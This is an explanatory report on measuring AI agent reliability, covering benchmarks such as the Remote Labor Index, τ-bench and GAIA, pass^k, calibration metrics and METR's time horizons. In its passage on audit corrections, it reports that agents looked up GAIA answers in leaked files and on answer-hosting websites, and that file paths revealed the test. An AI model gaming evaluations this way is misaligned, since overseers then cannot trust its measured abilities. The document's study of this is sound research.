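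For someone handing over work, the full-pass rate is usually more relevant than the mean score, because a machining plan that is 90% right may still ruin the part. But the mean score can be more useful to a professional who intends to finish the job anyway, because it better indicates how much work is left.

### Why scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ so much

In February 2026, the best win-or-tie rate on GDPval was 74%, while the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, even though both benchmarks compare AI work with a professional's.

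Brand and Burnham's comparison suggests that how well agents do depends largely on the type of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as office documents. Remote Labor Index projects had to be ones that people could judge by eye or ear, so more of them involve video, 3D models and design, which AI models are generally worse at than text. Consistent with this, the early successes on the index were mostly reports, data retrieval, simple audio editing, logos and charts built from code. By November, according to Welingelichte Kringen, agents still struggled most when many files had to be consistent with each other, as in a 3D house that must look right from every side.

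There is little reason to think that project length causes most of the gap, even though the average project takes a professional 29 hours on the Remote Labor Index and seven on GDPval. CAIS found that agents were no less successful on the projects that had taken people longer, which is why it doesn't use time horizons for this benchmark. That pattern is uncertain because agents succeeded so rarely. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music that a skilled person transcribes quickly. The number of separate parts may matter more than length, because one missing animation can make the whole earbuds project fail.

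The standard of acceptance probably explains less of the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index results than it seems to. Asking whether a client would accept the work can be more lenient than asking which of two pieces of work an expert prefers, even though it sounds stricter. Experts rated almost half of GPT-5's losses on GDPval as usable but weaker than the professional's work. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators could pass some work like that if it met the brief and wasn't significantly worse.

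### How far poor tools are to blame

Low scores may also understate what the models can do. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop used for the Remote Labor Index, so agents have to use less capable alternatives. The early command-line scaffold also pushed agents towards a particular video generator that often garbled text. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to manage 79 custom tools, many of which only wrap standard software that the model probably already knows how to use.

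In Agents' Last Exam, the scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, another coding scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores varied less, from 19.1% in the worst scaffold to 24.0% in the best. When Sun and colleagues kept the scaffold fixed and changed the model, scores ranged from 4.3% to 21.1%. They estimate that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold.

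Giving agents professional software doesn't seem to be enough to solve the problem either. Agents' Last Exam includes Windows machines with programs that professionals use, such as Adobe After Effects, and the best agent in the paper still failed three quarters of the tasks. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents rarely used it and wrote scripts instead. The researchers attributed about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach.

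Poor tools probably lowered agents' scores somewhat, particularly in the first Remote Labor Index results, but they don't explain most of the failures. A company deciding what to delegate also has to use the tools that exist. An agent that can't operate the design software can't do the design work, even if the underlying model might manage with a better interface.

### One brief and one delivery

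All of these benchmarks give the agent a complete brief and accept one delivery. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers who had already finished the jobs supplied the briefs and files, and the researchers asked for anything missing. The brief may therefore answer questions the freelancer originally had to ask the client, such as which wall to move.

The format can also be unfair to the agent, because evaluators compare its only version with the professional's final one, which may have been revised twice after client feedback. The critic can ask for changes, but it has no information about the client's wishes beyond the brief. APEX-Agents is slightly closer to office work because the agent has to find the relevant files, but it still can't ask a colleague which ones are out of date.

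The headline scores don't show whether an agent can repeat its successes either. On the Remote Labor Index, three people evaluate the same deliverable for each project. This makes the verdict more dependable but doesn't show what the agent would produce next time. Sun and colleagues ran some systems three times on Agents' Last Exam, and the mean scores usually varied by only one to three points, but an average can stay that steady even if the agent passes different tasks on each run.

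As with the two refund agents, Fable 5.2 could be succeeding on the same 99 projects every time or on different ones. If it has a 41.3% chance on every project, it would succeed twice in a row on the same project only 17% of the time. In that case, a design studio would have to check every deliverable, and the automated judge's results suggest that a person would have to do the checking.

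## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

Researchers have to run the same task several times to find out whether an agent would repeat its successes. Few benchmarks do this, partly because of the cost. Yao and colleagues reported that one attempt at a τ-bench refund task cost about 61 cents in 2024, including the model that played the customer. CAIS set a limit of $150 per attempt for Claude Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index, so eight attempts at one project could cost $1,200.

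### pass@k and pass^k

The measure *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits programming, where tests can pick out a working solution from many attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks.

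The two refund agents from earlier show how much these measures can differ. Agent A always fails the same kind of request, while Agent B fails at random.

| | One attempt | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |

Agent B's chance of succeeding in all eight trials (pass^8) is only $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, even though it is almost certain to succeed at least once.

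In practice, nobody knows an agent's true success rate on a task. Researchers run the task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum k} = \text{average of } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@k} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. The estimate of pass^k is therefore the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts. There are ten possible pairs of attempts, and six of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate would give 0.64, which is too high on average. The estimate of pass@2 is 1, because every pair contains at least one success.

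Dividing pass^k by the ordinary success rate gives the chance that an agent would succeed on the next k − 1 attempts at a task it has just completed. For seven more attempts, that chance is 100% for Agent A and 48% for Agent B.

### What τ-bench found in 2024

Each attempt at a τ-bench task starts with the same customer request and the same database state, but the model simulating the customer words its messages differently. pass^k therefore measures whether the agent can handle different conversations about the same request.

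The best agent in the original study used GPT-4o and completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on an average attempt. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was under 25%.

If GPT-4o had had a 61.2% chance of success on every retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always succeeded on the same 61.2% of tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61.2%. Its actual pass^8 was between these values. It could do some tasks dependably and others only sometimes, and after one success it had at most a 41% chance of succeeding on all of the next seven attempts at the same task.

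Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failed retail conversations. In 55% of them the agent used or gave the wrong details, for example by choosing a lamp that didn't match what the customer had asked for. In another 25% it made the wrong decision, such as when a customer wanted to exchange two items and the agent exchanged one immediately, even though the policy allowed only one exchange per order. In the remaining 19% it completed only part of a request.

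Removing the policy from the agent's instructions lowered GPT-4o's retail score only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that most of its successes came from common sense. Even succeeding on a retail task every time would therefore be weak evidence that an agent follows written rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, removing the policy lowered GPT-4o's score from 33.2% to 10.8%.

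### Wrong answer keys and tasks that need no action

The 24 faulty airline tasks in the original τ-bench had problems such as incorrect answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions, according to the *Benchmark* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Princeton researchers run.

These errors distort measures of reliability. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that handles the request correctly every time is marked wrong every time, so it looks consistent but incapable. If it is rightly confident in its work, it also looks overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, agents' success rates rose and their confidence matched their results better, but their consistency didn't reliably improve.

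In December 2025, the leaderboard's maintainers withdrew one agent's results because its scaffold contained examples from the test, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) developed the successor, τ²-bench. It adds a telecom company whose customers have their own tools, so the agent sometimes has to guide a customer through a fix instead of doing it directly. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide customers than when they controlled everything themselves. Sierra, the AI company behind both benchmarks, has since corrected many of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, partly in response to outside reports.

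Some tasks are also easy to pass without doing much. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how well benchmark graders work, found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solutions never change the database. An agent that changed nothing would pass the database check on all 24 every time.

### Repeat success in 2026

Sierra reported that by March 2026, the best models routinely completed more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on one attempt. It then released τ-Knowledge, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, completed 25.5% of these tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four of four attempts (pass^4). After one success, it had a 36% chance of succeeding on all of the next three attempts.

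Difficulty finding the relevant documents explains only some of the failures. Even when Sierra gave agents the documents directly, the best score on one attempt was about 40%.

CAR-bench also runs every task several times. Its organisers published these results for models they ran on a development set. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | Chance of two more successes after one |
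|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 54% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 52% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 38% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47% | 31% | 66% |

GPT-5.2 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on one attempt but five points lower when all three attempts must succeed. It scores three points higher than GPT-5 on one attempt but no higher on three. These gaps are small enough that luck could explain them. The differences between task types are much larger. Opus 4.6 succeeded three times in a row on 80% of the ordinary tasks, but on only 48% of those that test for hallucination and 46% of those with ambiguous requests.

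Some of the variation between repeated runs comes from the grading rather than the agent. *Veritas* excluded two SymPy tasks from SWE-bench Verified because their verdicts changed between repeats. An agent could submit identical code twice on such a task and get different verdicts.

### How the Princeton study measured reliability

pass^k covers only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues, in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used twelve metrics to assess the four dimensions introduced earlier.

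| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | How well success holds up when tools fail |
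| | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats and field names change |
| | Rewording | How well it holds up when someone rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
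| | Harm | How mild the violations are when they happen |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench. The other was GAIA, whose 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. Its questions have short factual answers, and people usually get more than 90% of them right.

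Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user. For example, it shortened a question about the population of the French capital to "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". They also made tools fail at random and changed details such as date formats and the names of database fields. Each robustness score is the agent's success rate under the changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1.

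The outcome-consistency formula from earlier, $(2p-1)^2$, gives a task run five times a score of 1 if all the runs have the same result, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

### Scoring an agent's confidence

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent, after every task, how confident it was from 0 to 100 that its work was correct.

To measure *calibration*, they group tasks by the agent's stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of tasks the agent got right. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. If an agent claims 90% confidence on ten refunds and gets six right, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.7.

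Agent B would be perfectly calibrated if it claimed 90% confidence on every refund, but this wouldn't help the shop find the bad ones. *Discrimination* measures how well an agent's confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and Princeton HAL's *Methodology* page counts a tie as half. Agent B would score 0.5, the same as guessing. Agent A would score 1 if it were less confident about split-card refunds than about everything else.

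The *Brier score* combines the two:

$$\text{Brier score} = 1 - \text{average of } (c - y)^2$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If Agent B always claims 0.9, it loses 0.01 on each success and 0.81 on each failure, which gives a score of 0.91. Agent A would score 1 if it claimed 1 for the nine kinds of request it can handle and 0 for the tenth. (In most of the literature, the Brier score is the average error itself, so lower is better. The Princeton version subtracts it from 1.)

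Any customer can use this method. More sophisticated methods need either access to a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer, or labelled data for training a separate predictor. But an unnamed reviewer on PREreview, a site that publishes reviews of preprints, objects that models' reports of their own confidence are often poorly calibrated and can change with the wording of the question. The agents also gave their ratings only after finishing, so a shop could use them to choose which refunds to check but not which requests to keep away from the agent.

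### What the study found

Across all 15 agents on Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Even a score of 0.87 means that roughly 14% to 20% of tasks had both successes and failures over five runs, depending on how evenly the runs split. At 0.55, the range is 47% to 70%.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order of those actions. Some of this difference is built into the metrics, because runs with the same order must also have the same mix of actions, but not vice versa. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

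Agents coped well with tool faults but less well with rephrased requests. The median score across the 15 agents was 1.00 for faults and 0.87 for rephrasing. On Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, one agent completed 59.2% of tasks under normal conditions and did just as well with faults. Its rephrasing score of 0.84 means that its success rate fell to about 50% when GPT-4o rephrased the customer's request.

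Rabanser and colleagues call this contrast counterintuitive, but a mild fault test may explain it. The test triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, the test software then retries the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees an error only if all three retries fail, which would happen on about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would then see no errors in about four out of five tasks. In the paper's text, however, the agent does the retrying, so the actual software may work differently.

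The rewording test can make agents look less robust than they are. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information when rewording each request, then filtered out formatting errors and very short versions. That filter wouldn't catch a version that had lost a detail, and failing on such a request isn't a lack of robustness. Still, the differences between models are informative because a good agent has to handle messages from hurried customers.

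Rewording hurt agents more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm, but on an open-ended question it can lead the agent to a completely different web search.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, and Claude models were generally the best. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated on GAIA, and got worse in some of the newest models. No agent scored above 0.75 for discrimination on either benchmark. On the airline tasks, most agents' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to trust, so a shop using them would have to check every refund. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

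To measure safety, the researchers had GPT-4o check the airline conversations for broken rules. Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### A wrong formula and leaked answers

The first public version of the study contained an error in its outcome-consistency formula. The researchers divided the variance of each task's results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But they used the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a larger population, so the ratio was 1.25 whenever the five runs disagreed. This gave −0.25, which the formula replaced with 0. A task with four successes and one failure therefore scored 0, the same as a task with three successes and two failures.

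Four readers independently reported the problem, and Princeton HAL now uses $(2p-1)^2$, which gives these two tasks 0.36 and 0.04. With only five runs, the corrected formula still somewhat overestimates consistency. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would have a true consistency of 0 but score about 0.20 on average, because its five results would sometimes match by chance. Agent B would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

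The researchers also closed three routes by which agents could reach GAIA's answers:

- Each task's input file contained the correct answer. The scaffold gave the agent only part of the file but left the whole file in a folder it could open.
- The paths to attached files contained GAIA's name, which told the agent that it was taking a well-known test.
- Copies of the answers were online, and in many cases agents went straight to a site that hosted them.

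The same audit found that agents had failed every task with an Excel spreadsheet because a piece of software was missing. These failures made the agents look less capable than they were, but also more consistent, since they failed those tasks every time.

### Did reliability really improve only a little?

After these corrections, Rabanser and colleagues still conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. The evidence that agents remain inconsistent is strong, but it is much harder to say how far reliability has lagged behind capability, because that depends on how the overall score is calculated.

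That score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but excludes safety. The table compares five agents on the tracker, identified by their success rates.

| Success rate | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
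| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The agent with a 16.7% success rate has an outcome consistency of 0.80, nearly as high as the best agents', mainly because it fails most tasks every time. An agent that improves from almost always failing to succeeding half the time will usually become less consistent on this measure, and its consistency will recover only as it gets close to always succeeding. A trend line through models at different stages of this improvement could therefore look flat despite real progress. Rabanser and colleagues saw a similar effect on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on the hardest questions, probably because they kept failing them.

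The average also hides differences between agents. Among the three agents that succeed about half the time, the one with the least consistent outcomes has the highest overall reliability. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so raising it from 0.55 to 0.87, the lowest and highest values among the 15 agents, would add less than 0.04. Scores for handling faults and changes of format make up another two ninths, and most agents already score close to 1 on both. The PREreview reviewer also criticises the equal weights, because a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures.

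Higher accuracy can also raise an agent's predictability score even if its confidence is no better at separating successes from failures. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 100% confidence on every task would score 0.80 for calibration, 0.80 for its Brier score and 0.50 for discrimination. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80.0%, scored almost the same, with 0.80, 0.81 and 0.54. By contrast, the agent with the highest overall reliability succeeded on 74.6% of tasks and scored 0.93, 0.84 and 0.75, so its confidence carried useful information.

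The test settings may have hidden some progress in consistency. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the older, non-reasoning type of model, which should make its runs more alike. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting, so the researchers ran them with default settings. Several of the newest models are reasoning models, so they may look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions.

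There is also no natural way to compare a gain in accuracy with a gain in reliability. From the lowest-scoring agent on the tracker to the highest, the success rate rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, while overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability gain looks much smaller as a raw increase, but the two gains are closer when measured by how far each agent falls short of a perfect score. The failure rate shrinks by 70% and the reliability shortfall by 58%.

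The comparisons between successive models are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. That result comes from one benchmark and one scaffold, and reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks. The study doesn't cover models released since June 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

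### Will more capable agents be reliable anyway?

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because sufficiently capable agents will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming complete confidence. Their data give the objection some support. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, the correlation between success rate and overall reliability is about 0.92, partly because the reliability score rewards accuracy.

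They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve. How much two agents with the same success rate can differ in pass^8 depends on that rate. For a given average, pass^8 is lowest when the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task, and highest when it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

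| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

We can infer very little about whether an agent can repeat its successes from an average success rate of 80%, which is about the highest on the tracker. The same is true of the 80% success rate that METR uses for one version of its time horizons. If the average were 99%, we would know most of the answer.

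The researchers' reply is weaker for businesses with easy tasks. A company can give its agent only routine requests, on which it may already succeed 99% of the time. But high scores on easy tasks can still hide inconsistency, as Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions showed.

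## Does a longer time horizon mean an agent can be relied on for longer work?

An agent may complete nearly every five-minute task and fail nearly every two-day one, but a single success rate averages the two together. METR's *time horizon* relates success to task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes. It is the length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

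The longest 50% horizon grew from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026. A 50% horizon of 16 hours means that METR expects the agent to fail half of all 16-hour tasks, so it doesn't show how much work a company can hand over. Estimating how short a task must be before the agent almost never fails is much harder than estimating the 50% horizon.

### Timing people, then fitting a curve

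METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can score all of them. The tasks range from ones that take a person about a second to ones that take more than 20 hours.

For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to finish as quickly as they could, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person completes in an hour and another in four hours counts as two hours long.

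The agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve treats time logarithmically, so going from 10 to 20 minutes reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 to 20 hours. The horizon for any other success rate $p$ is

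$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours. Its 80% horizon is one hour if the slope $\beta$ is 1, but only 15 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.5. Someone who needs dependable work therefore has as much reason to care about the slope as about the 50% horizon.

### Human hours and running time

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, though people often take it to be how long the agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task.

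Time horizons are also based on how long tasks take people who don't know the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the project could finish the same work sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around its horizon at the time. The agent always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed each task in the mixed group half the time, it would have an 83% chance of passing a task again after passing it once. The horizon doesn't show which tasks belong to which group.

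### From minutes to a working week

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The first five rows are the estimates METR published in January 2026. The last row is the March estimate, with the range that METR's Ajeya Cotra gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
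| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, listing its time horizon as "at least 16 hours" and noting that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

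Two revisions changed METR's time horizon estimates. In January, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. In March, it fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which had penalised steep curves and made every curve slightly too shallow. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

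From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Since 2024, it has doubled every 89 days on the January suite, compared with 109 days on the older suite. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the choice of tasks.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week,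 and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 2.5 times the task length at which METR stopped trusting its previous suite, but the tasks have changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### From 50% to 99%

Unsupervised work usually needs a success rate far above 50% or 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher rates. If a long task is a chain of steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result, an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work. Its success rate would then be

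$$p(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}$$

An agent with this failure rate succeeds on 50% of tasks that match its time horizon in length and on 25% of tasks twice that length. Completing the longer task is like completing the shorter one twice in a row, so the success rate is calculated the same way as pass^k.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's formula gives an 80% horizon of $289 \times \ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 93$ minutes and a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. But METR's 80% horizon for the model was 27 minutes. A logistic curve through METR's 50% and 80% horizons has a $\beta$ of about 0.58 and gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds.

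METR has also tried a *Weibull* curve, which lets the chance of failure per minute rise or fall as a task goes on.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Logistic | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Weibull | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds |

A four-minute task could be a small but useful bug fix, while very little paid work takes seven seconds. Whether this agent could do anything useful at 99% reliability therefore depends on which curve is used.

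The gap between 93 and 27 minutes rules out the same constant failure rate on every task. But Ord's idea could still be right for each task separately if the agent fails at a much higher rate on some tasks than on others. It would then fail high-rate tasks even when they were short, and pass some low-rate tasks even when they were long. Averaging the tasks together would give a shallower curve than any single task has. GPT-5's split between tasks it always passes and tasks it always fails fits that explanation.

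### Failures on easy tasks

The 27-minute figure is also less certain than it looks. METR read it off the fitted curve rather than measuring an 80% pass rate on a group of 27-minute tasks. At the time, the curve still contained the error that METR corrected in March.

Failures on very easy tasks also distort the curve. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so when an agent fails a few, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make those failures more probable. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

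METR demonstrated the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Ord's formula, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours when the 50% horizon is nine hours. The altered results fit the formula better than the real ones, so much of the conflict with it comes from failures on short tasks.

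If the agent failed them because the tasks were faulty, the altered record is closer to the truth and the agent is more dependable than the original curve suggests. If it failed them because it makes occasional blunders, even the shortest job carries some risk. METR tried a version of the curve in which agents fail 0.5% of tasks however easy they are, inspired by research showing that people fail trivial tasks about 0.5% to 1% of the time. An agent that failed more than 1% of trivial tasks would have no 99% horizon.

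METR compared its standard curve with eleven alternatives by holding out families of similar tasks and testing how well each curve predicted the results on them. Several did about equally well, including the logistic and Weibull curves. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. The estimates would presumably differ much more at 99%, where there is less data to constrain them.

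A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about a model beyond the 50% horizon. The real slopes may well differ, but METR's data are too noisy to estimate them usefully for each model. A model that looks unusually reliable for its 50% horizon may just have succeeded on a few tasks by chance.

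Shortening a task may not improve reliability as much as a smooth curve suggests either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Within that range, a company that split its work into smaller pieces would gain very little reliability on each piece and would have more pieces that could fail.

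### What it would take to measure 99%

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

To be 95% confident that an agent fails no more than 1% of tasks of about ten minutes, METR would need to see it pass 299 different tasks of that length without a failure, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. METR's suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. Running the same few tasks many times would show only that the agent is dependable on those tasks.

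One broken task in a group of 50 of similar length would limit a perfect agent to a 98% success rate, and METR would then place its 99% horizon below that length. In the January revision, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Such flaws affect the 50% horizon much less, because at that level an agent also fails many sound tasks.

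METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That seems plausible, but it establishes only how fast the 99% horizon is growing, not its current length, which might be four minutes or seven seconds.

### Too few long tasks

The curve is also uncertain for the longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those. Researchers estimated the times for the other 26, sometimes with an expert's help.

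Such estimates can be far off. METR compared estimates with measured times where it had both, and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A task listed at 16 hours could easily take four. The longest estimates are also the most likely to be too high, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the list. METR's rough correction for this would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR warns against relying on the exact figures.

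METR's estimates also have a bias in the opposite direction. They leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes difficult tasks look quicker than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November 2026 reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody has shown that they do.

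Because long tasks are scarce, a handful can change a model's horizon by hours. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 when METR excludes publicly available tasks. Most of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one where it succeeded every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Public tasks may have been in the model's training data, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

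Having so few tasks also makes the measure easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in an earlier suite that fell in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models. Most were cybersecurity or machine-learning exercises. Training a model heavily on those kinds of work, for whatever reason, could raise its time horizon a lot by helping it pass one or two more tasks.

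More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein stressed that the noise in the Opus 4.6 result was severe.

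### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

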